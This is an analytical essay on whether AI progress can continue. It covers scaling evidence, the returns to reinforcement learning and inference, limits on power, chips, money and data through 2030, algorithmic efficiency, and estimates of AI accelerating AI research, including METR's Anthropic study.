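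A better test measures how well the best models perform at each level of training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, many of them from the same leaderboard that Hooker used. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training. This score rose with compute along an S-curve on all six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics set.

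Hooker's finding and this one are compatible. Many large models on the leaderboard are badly trained, so a good small model can beat them, but the best models trained with a lot of computing still do better than the best trained with a little. Scores followed computing less closely among the original pretrained models than among the post-trained ones, and some pretrained models scored lower than others that had used less computing. Computing seems to determine more reliably how good a model can become than how good it is when pretraining ends.

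Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to older models and checked them against models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and science, the share of new models that scored below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected share, so the ceiling for a given amount of pretraining compute had barely moved. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, as later developers used better techniques to get higher scores from the same amount of compute.

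This is good evidence that more computing still helps, but it has limits. The shape of the fitted curve doesn't allow scores to fall as computing rises. Zhang and colleagues also found that the curve's prediction error on newer models was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored computing. Most of the models were ones that anyone can download, so the results don't establish how much the largest companies gain from their much larger budgets.

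### What reinforcement learning buys

In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to attempt a problem and then receive a single piece of feedback, such as whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But reinforcement learning doesn't require the model to imitate anyone, so it can discover methods that no person has written down.

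Companies publish very little about how far reinforcement learning scales. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) relies mainly on charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. Two of them show o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. Multiplying the inference compute by 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

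Converting the scores to odds makes the difference easier to see. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, so each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies them by 4. In the other chart, the odds roughly double with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering both o1 and o3, shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so there too the odds slightly more than double with each tenfold increase.

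On these figures, reinforcement learning has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference to produce the same gain, so Ord concludes that 10,000 times the reinforcement learning gives about the same boost as 100 times the inference. He found the same pattern on other tests. OpenAI's o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's performance with a third of the reasoning tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens o3 used, as one would expect if its reinforcement learning had also grown tenfold, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it did.

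These poor returns hardly mattered at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of training compute. The table extends an example from Ord in which reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the row above, and each tenfold increase should produce about the same gain in ability.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
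|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.01 | |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.1 | 9% |
| Equal to pretraining | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 times pretraining | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning costs almost nothing, but the last costs nearly ten times as much as everything before it. A chart xAI released in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much computing as its pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability after GPT-5, but thought further gains of this kind would then no longer be cheap.

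Once reinforcement learning uses most of a company's training compute, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. With unchanged methods, that increase would only double a model's odds on a test like AIME.

Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, which he equates to about a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Earlier research suggests that this is equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference compute, and therefore to a million times the reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

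Ord's millionfold figure comes from multiplying several rough estimates, so small changes in them change it a lot. If better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute (the slope on OpenAI's charts), reinforcement learning would be as efficient as inference, and the figure would fall to a thousand.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) gives reasons to think that such improvements are possible. It describes a study in which a newer training method, Scaled RL, had more than twice the slope of a common one, GRPO, on comparable benchmarks. The study used far less computing than o1 or o3, so the result may not hold at their scale. Epoch also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise early on, when reinforcement learning was so cheap, and that companies have since improved their methods and built better practice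 tasks. It advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", since Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers.

Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained models. On a broad test of knowledge, models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the best that post-training could produce with the same pretraining compute, but on mathematics and instruction-following they scored far below it. More post-training is therefore unlikely to help much with tasks that mainly require knowledge, and a company that wants a more knowledgeable model will probably have to pay for more pretraining.

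Models kept improving after Ord wrote, but this doesn't settle who is right about reinforcement learning, because companies don't reveal how much of it they use. The recovery in OpenAI's perplexity graph and GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning do count against his worry that the industry might be losing the ability to make models more intelligent, as opposed to giving them more time to reason. Ord believed that pretraining had stalled and that reinforcement learning was near its limit, which would leave longer reasoning as the only way to turn more computing into better results.

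### Longer thinking and its price

Inference compute helps because a model that writes out more reasoning can break a problem into smaller steps, try several approaches and check its work. A hundredfold increase often takes a model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark that rewards reasoning. Ord found this pattern on AIME for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 for many OpenAI models. But some models level off below 80% however long they reason, and others need a larger increase.

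Longer reasoning also produced most of the early gains that people credited to reinforcement learning. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built from. When both used the same number of tokens, the new model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. If each answer takes 30 times as many tokens, the same chips can produce only a thirtieth as many answers. Leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so reasoning can't keep getting ten times longer without pushing prices beyond what most users will pay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the extreme example of an early version of o3, which used an enormous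 amount of computing on a puzzle that he thinks a person would solve for less than $5.

Epoch agrees that reinforcement learning improves models largely through longer outputs, and that new abilities are therefore expensive at first. Its main objection is that the cost then falls, because hardware gets cheaper, developers find ways to run models more efficiently, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, and models learn to reason in fewer words.

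For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

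In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) analysed a large set of benchmark prices. They found that much of the progress in top scores had been possible only because people used more expensive models, but that the price of any given score had fallen remarkably fast. An employer's bills may therefore rise if it always wants the best model, but fall if it is happy with last year's abilities.

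Epoch gives two reasons for caution about its estimate. Small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so costs may be falling more slowly than the estimate suggests. There is also probably a size below which a model can't work well as a general agent, however well it is trained.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains another reason rising bills can be misleading. A model may be using more computing on the same task, or it may be doing larger tasks that no earlier model could finish, which take more computing just as a house takes more work to build than a shed. Only the first is a sign of declining returns.

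Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. A model fails half of such tasks, so an employer might have to pay for two attempts to get one success, which would raise the share to about 6%. Checking which attempt succeeded could cost much more, since a person may have to do it. Even so, if the estimate is right, the main obstacle to companies using AI for most work of this kind is still that the models fail too often, not that computing is too expensive.

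The average cost may also matter less than what the most expensive answers can achieve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that poor returns probably limit how widely people will use long reasoning, but asks whether a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query never could. Someone would have to pay for such a result only once. If costs keep falling at Epoch's rate, the same query would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 two years later.

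## How long can computing power, electricity, money and data keep growing?

Developers who rely on scaling have to keep multiplying their resources, because using a hundred times as much computing power removes only about half of a model's avoidable error. So far they have managed it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone adoption only doubled annually in its fastest years, from 1980 to 1987.

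The institute's researchers then asked whether this pace could continue until 2030. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fourfold growth each year would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade, ten thousand times as much and about as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They judged that a training run of this size would probably be feasible. They expected electricity to run short first and chips second, and they left open whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed.

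The table gives their estimates. The last column adds the years in which fourfold growth, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, would reach the two ends of each range.

| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run it would allow | When fourfold growth gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2027 to 2030 |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2028 to 2031 |
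| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s, or the equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2029 to 2032 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2028 to 2034 |
| Delays during training | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | 2031 to 2034 |

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, and researchers count chips of different speeds by how many H100s they equal.

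The dates are rough because the supply figures are for 2030, and less will be available in 2028 and more in 2034. But in each of the first four rows, the pessimistic estimate is below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the trend could end before 2030 if even one of those estimates proves right.

### Electricity

The researchers based their estimate of the 2030 run's power needs on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100 GPUs. Each needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts.

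A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but it would need less than 5,000 times the power. The researchers expected chips to do about four times as much work per watt by 2030. Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would roughly double that, and making the run three times as long would cut the power it needs to a third. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

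American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so 6 gigawatts is little more than 1% of the supply. Bringing that much power to one place is much harder. Even an aluminium smelter needs only about a gigawatt. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said there were sites for a 1-gigawatt data centre but that a site for 5 gigawatts would be hard to find. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. When Amazon sought up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities challenged the deal because they thought Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

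A later Epoch study found that the power needs of AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If that trend continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses.

Construction has kept up so far. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest site's capacity would have to double about every 14 months to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030. That is slightly slower than the past trend, but each doubling would require a larger site than the industry has ever built.

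Companies can also split a training run between data centres in different regions. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and the researchers thought 90 was achievable by 2030. Web services and other ordinary uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, that run could use about 8 gigawatts. The links between sites would have to carry a lot of data, but the researchers didn't expect this to be a major obstacle.

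Companies can get more electricity if they pay for it early enough. Gas or solar plants could expand the supply within three to five years of a decision to build them, and the researchers estimate that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A company that wants such plants running in 2030 would have to commit to them by 2027.

Energy is unlikely to run short worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that AI data centres will use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if current growth continues, though it says the share could easily pass 2%. Electric cars may use about 2% by then.

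### Opposition to data centres

Getting permission to build data centres may come to limit growth more than the supply of electricity does. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The following week, Stanford's AI100 panel also reported a growing backlash and warned that the construction boom was straining supplies of energy and fresh water.

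These votes probably overstate how hostile Americans in general are to data centres, since people are most likely to force a vote where a project has already angered them. A company that loses in one county can try another. But few places can supply a gigawatt, and delay is a serious problem for an industry that grows this fast. If the computing for the largest training run has to quadruple every year, a data centre that opens a year late will have only a quarter of the capacity its owner needs by then.

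### Chips

AI chip manufacturers have to join each processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were limiting production. It used manufacturers' expansion plans to estimate that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for a training run in 2030, even with several developers competing for chips and many chips being used to answer users. That would allow 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times the target.

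The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* in the Croatian magazine Mreža. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of it, and Google's and Amazon's for most of the rest. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth over the past year at 2.6-fold. Growth may be slowing, though the two estimates could be counting different things. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

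Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) suggests why the growth was so fast at first. Before ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips without much trouble. Huge amounts of digital text were also available. The essay predicts that some of these advantages will run out. It also claims that the world's AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but growth of 3.3-fold a year would have produced only about a 170-fold increase by the spring of 2026.

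The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power, so these runs take a rising share of it. This was easy while the share was small. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it was under way.

That share can't rise forever. A company with a third of the world's capacity that used 80% of it for a single run would be using about 26% of the total. Most companies couldn't spare that much. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, expects inference to take up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. If that company kept two-thirds of its chips for inference, it could put at most 11% of the world's total into one run. The table shows how long it would take a run that grows 4.5-fold a year to reach each limit, starting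 from 2.5% in 2025.

| Growth in the world's AI computing | Years until one run takes 11% | Years until one run takes 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year (the forecast in *AI in 2030*) | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2.6-fold a year (the past year) | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 3.3-fold a year (the average since 2022) | 4.8 | 7.6 |

If the largest training runs kept growing at last year's rate, they would reach these limits between 2028 and 2030. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Longer training runs would delay this somewhat, because they get more work out of the same chips.

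### Time

A company with unlimited chips would still need time to train a model, because each training step depends on the one before. In each step, the chips pass a batch of text through the model's layers, work back through them to calculate how each of the model's numbers should change, and then make those changes.

A developer can use more chips by making each batch larger. Beyond a certain size, though, the model learns little more from a larger batch, so the developer has to run more batches one after another. Larger models also take longer to complete each step. Epoch AI estimated that with 2024 hardware, these delays would limit a training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Faster connections between chips, or a different way of linking them, would raise the limit. The limit probably won't matter this decade, since even the low end of the estimate is fifteen times the 2030 target.

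The length of training runs is likely to matter sooner. Heffernan cites Epoch figures that break down the growth of frontier training since 2018. Developers have used 1.7 times as many chips each year, the chips have become 1.4 times as fast, and the runs have become 1.5 times as long. (Together these make 3.6-fold growth, a little less than the usual estimate of four to five.)

According to the 2024 study, a training run is unlikely to last longer than a year, because by then the company would prefer to start again with better methods. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 lasted 72 days. If run length grows 1.5-fold each year, it will reach a full year by 2028. If runs then stopped getting longer, while chips kept improving and growing in number as before, growth in training compute would slow to 2.4-fold a year, even without a shortage of chips, power or money.

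### Money

According to PYMNTS, the hardware cost of a leading AI supercomputer has doubled every year since 2019, and a system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion if that trend continues. *AI in 2030* puts this at close to 1% of US output. A company would use the machine for many purposes, so Epoch AI estimates that developing a single model would cost billions of dollars.

Total investment is already much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI and some goes to other countries, but comparing it with the size of the US economy is still useful. The table is based on assumed US output of $32 trillion in 2026, growing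 by 5% a year including inflation. On these assumptions, the four companies' spending starts at about 2.3% of output.

| Share of US output | First year above it if spending grows 77% a year | First year above it if spending grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2028 | 2029 |
| 10% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2034 |

Four companies seem very unlikely to spend a tenth of US output on equipment, so their spending can probably keep growing at its recent rate for only another two or three years. If growth slowed to 40% a year, it could last into the early 2030s.

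Computing power would keep growing even if spending only kept pace with the economy, because chips keep improving. Their performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to an Epoch estimate that Heffernan quotes. If spending rose 5% a year, companies could buy about 1.6 times as much computing each year, far less than the fourfold growth in training compute that the industry is used to.

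Investors may also lose patience well before spending reaches a tenth of economic output. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030. In its favourable case, AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year and passes hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions.

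The AI100 panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", Constantin reports. The panel also noted that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025. If investors lost confidence in AI, falling share prices could make new data centres much harder to finance.

National statistics miss some of the benefit, because many people use AI for free. By early 2026, American consumers were getting about $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion in early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI companies could collect part of this by charging more. But even the whole amount would cover less than a quarter of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, so the investment makes sense only if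 businesses pay for much more AI.

The money also comes from very few companies. According to Second Thoughts, only five have been able to spend the billions needed to develop a cutting-edge model, and three of those have had little success. If one or two gave up, total spending could fall noticeably, although the others would find it easier to buy chips.

### Text

Many people expected data to run out first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using the same text several times. The paper projects that developers will be training on all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

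A rough calculation gives dates near the start of that range. The size and training compute of Llama 3.1 405B imply that Meta trained it on about 16 trillion tokens in 2024. According to Epoch AI, datasets had recently been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 300 trillion in 2027 and 1,000 trillion in late 2028.

The 2030 training run would need more text than people are likely to have published. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 800 trillion tokens. The central estimate for published text is 300 trillion tokens. Developers now tend to use more tokens per parameter than DeepMind did, which would increase the amount of text needed.

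Developers can train models on several kinds of data besides human text, though some are better than others. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* says AI may be running on "finite fuel" and warns that what looks like exponential growth may be approaching a ceiling set by data. That would be right if models could learn only from human text.

### Substitutes for new text

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass helped less, until further passes were a waste of computing power. Repetition can therefore delay the shortage by only a year or two, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes it.

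Epoch AI thought pictures, sound and video might triple the data available for training by 2030, which is why its range in the first table extends far above the stock of text. But an hour of video isn't necessarily as useful to a language model as an hour of reading, and Epoch AI expected these sources to help only moderately.

Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, has no obvious limit. But a model's mistakes can end up in the next model's training data. This risk is smaller when developers can check the output reliably. For example, they can use a program to test code or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and keep only the attempts that pass.

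Reinforcement learning uses checks like these, so developers can use computing power to generate training data as long as people keep supplying tasks. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that training compute could keep growing even if the supply of human data grew much more slowly. It thought that human text might run out by 2030 but that data in general would not.

Results from 2026 mostly support this. Models saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath, where programs can check the answers, but remained much weaker at METR's tasks that call for judgement. A shortage of good practice tasks could become as serious for work that needs judgement as a shortage of text would be for pretraining. *AI in 2030* predicts that specialist data will become increasingly valuable for the same reason.

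Pretraining hasn't stopped improving either. OpenAI's perplexity graph shows large gains in 2026, the first year in which Villalobos and colleagues thought the text might run out. The graph doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new data, repeated data, synthetic data or better methods, but the gains make it unlikely that OpenAI had already reached a hard limit.

The AI100 panel is gloomier and thinks developers are already running short of the data and affordable computing they need to keep scaling. Epoch's researchers agree that high-quality human text is becoming scarce, but think developers can get around the shortage.

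Neither group is completely neutral. A company with a large stake in scaling paid for *AI in 2030*, and the AI100 panel's twelve members include Sara Hooker, who had already argued that scaling was in decline. Results from 2026 fit Epoch's view of data better, but the panel has a stronger case on cost, since spending can't keep growing at 77% a year for long. The panel doesn't predict that AI will stall. It expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

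### If computing grows more slowly

Slower growth in computing wouldn't stop progress, but it could make it much slower. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, growth in METR's time horizon would slow in proportion. Starting from a doubling time of 196 days with fourfold growth in compute, the new doubling time would be

196 days × ln 4 / ln g

where g is the factor by which compute grows each year. The table applies this to a model that can do tasks of one working week (40 hours) and shows how long it would take to reach tasks of one working year (2,000 hours).

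| Growth in training compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from a working week to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year, as before | 6.4 months | 3 years |
| 2.4-fold, if runs stop getting longer | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| 1.6-fold, if spending only keeps pace with the economy | 19 months | 9 years |

These times may be too long, because the horizon has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the same method gives a little under two years with fourfold growth and about five years with 1.6-fold growth. With either doubling time, the slowest case takes about three times as long as the fastest.

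Researchers need computing to test their ideas, as the model assumes, but they might also respond to a shortage by looking harder for ways to use less of it. If they succeeded, the horizon would grow faster than the table shows. The model also uses a single trend from 2019 to 2025, when computing grew steadily, so there is no real slowdown to test it against.

Users might not immediately notice a slowdown in training. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If gains like this continue, companies could keep giving more people access to long-running agents, at falling prices, for some time after growth in their largest training runs slows.

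## Can better methods, or AI doing AI research, keep progress going?

Growth in computing power will probably slow within a few years, but developers can get more out of the chips they have. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, efficiency has doubled, and a company can train as if it owned twice as many chips.

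The NanoGPT speedrun is among the cleanest measurements of how much better methods speed up training. Volunteers must train a small model to the same prediction error on the same eight chips, so they can only save time by using better methods. So far, training has sped up by an average of four- or fivefold a year. But savings are easy to find on a small model with a single fixed target, and some of the tricks may not help with a large one.

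### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

Nobody runs such a contest for frontier models, so researchers have to compare models that differ in many ways at once. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests, from models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law that allowed for later models making better use of their size and data. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, which means efficiency rose nearly threefold a year.

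The confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to between about 20-fold and about 4,000-fold.

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score falls about sixfold a year. They put models on one scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how much computing older and newer models needed for the same score. It makes sense that this figure is higher than estimates based on predicting text, because some recent methods, such as training models to reason, raise benchmark scores without making a model any better at predicting text.

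Estimates of how fast other developers catch up with an earlier leader are higher still. A 2025 forum post by Aaron Scher is titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Followers know that the target is reachable, and they can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Leaders have neither advantage, so a sixtyfold rate wouldn't show that the frontier itself is moving that fast.

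Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much of that fall came from better algorithms. They looked only at models that anyone can download, since companies that run the same model compete mainly on price, and they subtracted the falling cost of hardware. This left about a threefold fall each year. Their figure is for running models and Ho's is for training them, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but their work does show that prices can fall tenfold without a tenfold gain in efficiency.

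### Effective compute if spending stops growing

Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates, with computing per dollar growing 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

Effective compute has therefore been growing roughly tenfold a year. The table shows how fast it would grow if spending levels off, and how long a hundredfold increase (roughly one numbered GPT generation) would take in each case.

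| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and efficiency grow as above | 11-fold a year | 1.9 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Spending stays flat, but efficiency grows sixfold a year | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| Spending and efficiency both stay flat | 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |

If spending levelled off and nothing else changed, progress would continue at about 60% of its former pace. With sixfold efficiency gains, it would hardly slow.

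But methods would probably improve more slowly, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, many of them on expensive chips, and a company with a flat budget could expand its experiments only as fast as chips got cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues even assume that better algorithms ultimately come from more computing. The true figure for flat spending is therefore probably between 1.5-fold and 4.5-fold a year.

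### Efficiency gains that depend on larger computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt the 4.5-fold figure. The gains that Ho and Besiroglu's team measured imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced those gains, Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another tenfold.

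Most of the missing gain came from inventions that help more as models get bigger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer is modestly better than the LSTM when both are small, and its advantage grows with the amount of computing used. After accounting for this, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

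An invention like this makes it misleading to multiply the two kinds of growth as if they were independent. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one on today's largest computers and four times as efficient on computers ten times larger. A researcher looking back after the larger computers arrive will credit the extra doubling to better algorithms, but that doubling would not have happened without the computers. If spending stopped growing, much of that gain would be lost too.

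It is less clear how much of today's progress works this way. The experiments were small, and the team had to extrapolate far beyond them. The result also depends mostly on a design from 2017, and training models to reason may not follow the same pattern.

### When a self-improvement loop sustains itself

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding better AI methods. If AI systems speed up AI research, each improvement can help bring about the next. Specialists call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they use the phrase for anything from an assistant that writes a researcher's code to a system that designs its own successor.

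Two numbers determine how strong the loop is. The first, r, is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that a company gets from each doubling of its research effort. If good ideas become hard to find, r is low. The second, f, is the number of doublings of research effort that the company gets from each doubling of efficiency, because its AI is now better at research.

An improvement then brings about a further improvement r × f times its size. If r × f is 0.5, one doubling of efficiency leads to half a doubling more, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches two doublings. As long as r × f is below 1, the steady pace of progress is

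pace with the loop = pace without it / (1 − r × f)

If r × f is exactly 1, efficiency would keep growing even if the company hired nobody and bought no chips. If it is above 1, growth would keep speeding up until ideas became much harder to find or something else ran short.

The need for experiments makes this condition harder to meet. If chips for experiments matter as much as labour, doubling labour alone raises total research effort by only half a doubling. Then, even if each doubling of efficiency doubled a company's labour, f would be only 0.5, and r would have to reach 2.

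In July 2026, METR economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham used the organization's *Notes* to introduce a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

In an essay for the newsletter Noahpinion, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, "let alone run away". In the formula, that would put r × f at about 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%.

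He does expect AI to do research by itself one day, and to progress very fast compared with other technologies. He also thinks AI will far surpass people in fields where software can generate endless practice problems and check the answers, as it already has at chess. But he doubts that a loop with diminishing returns can turn into a runaway one without a conceptual breakthrough. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

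### METR's study inside Anthropic

Naam relied on what companies had published, but METR's staff had access to internal information at one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, they studied whether AI was speeding up research there, using scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

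Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

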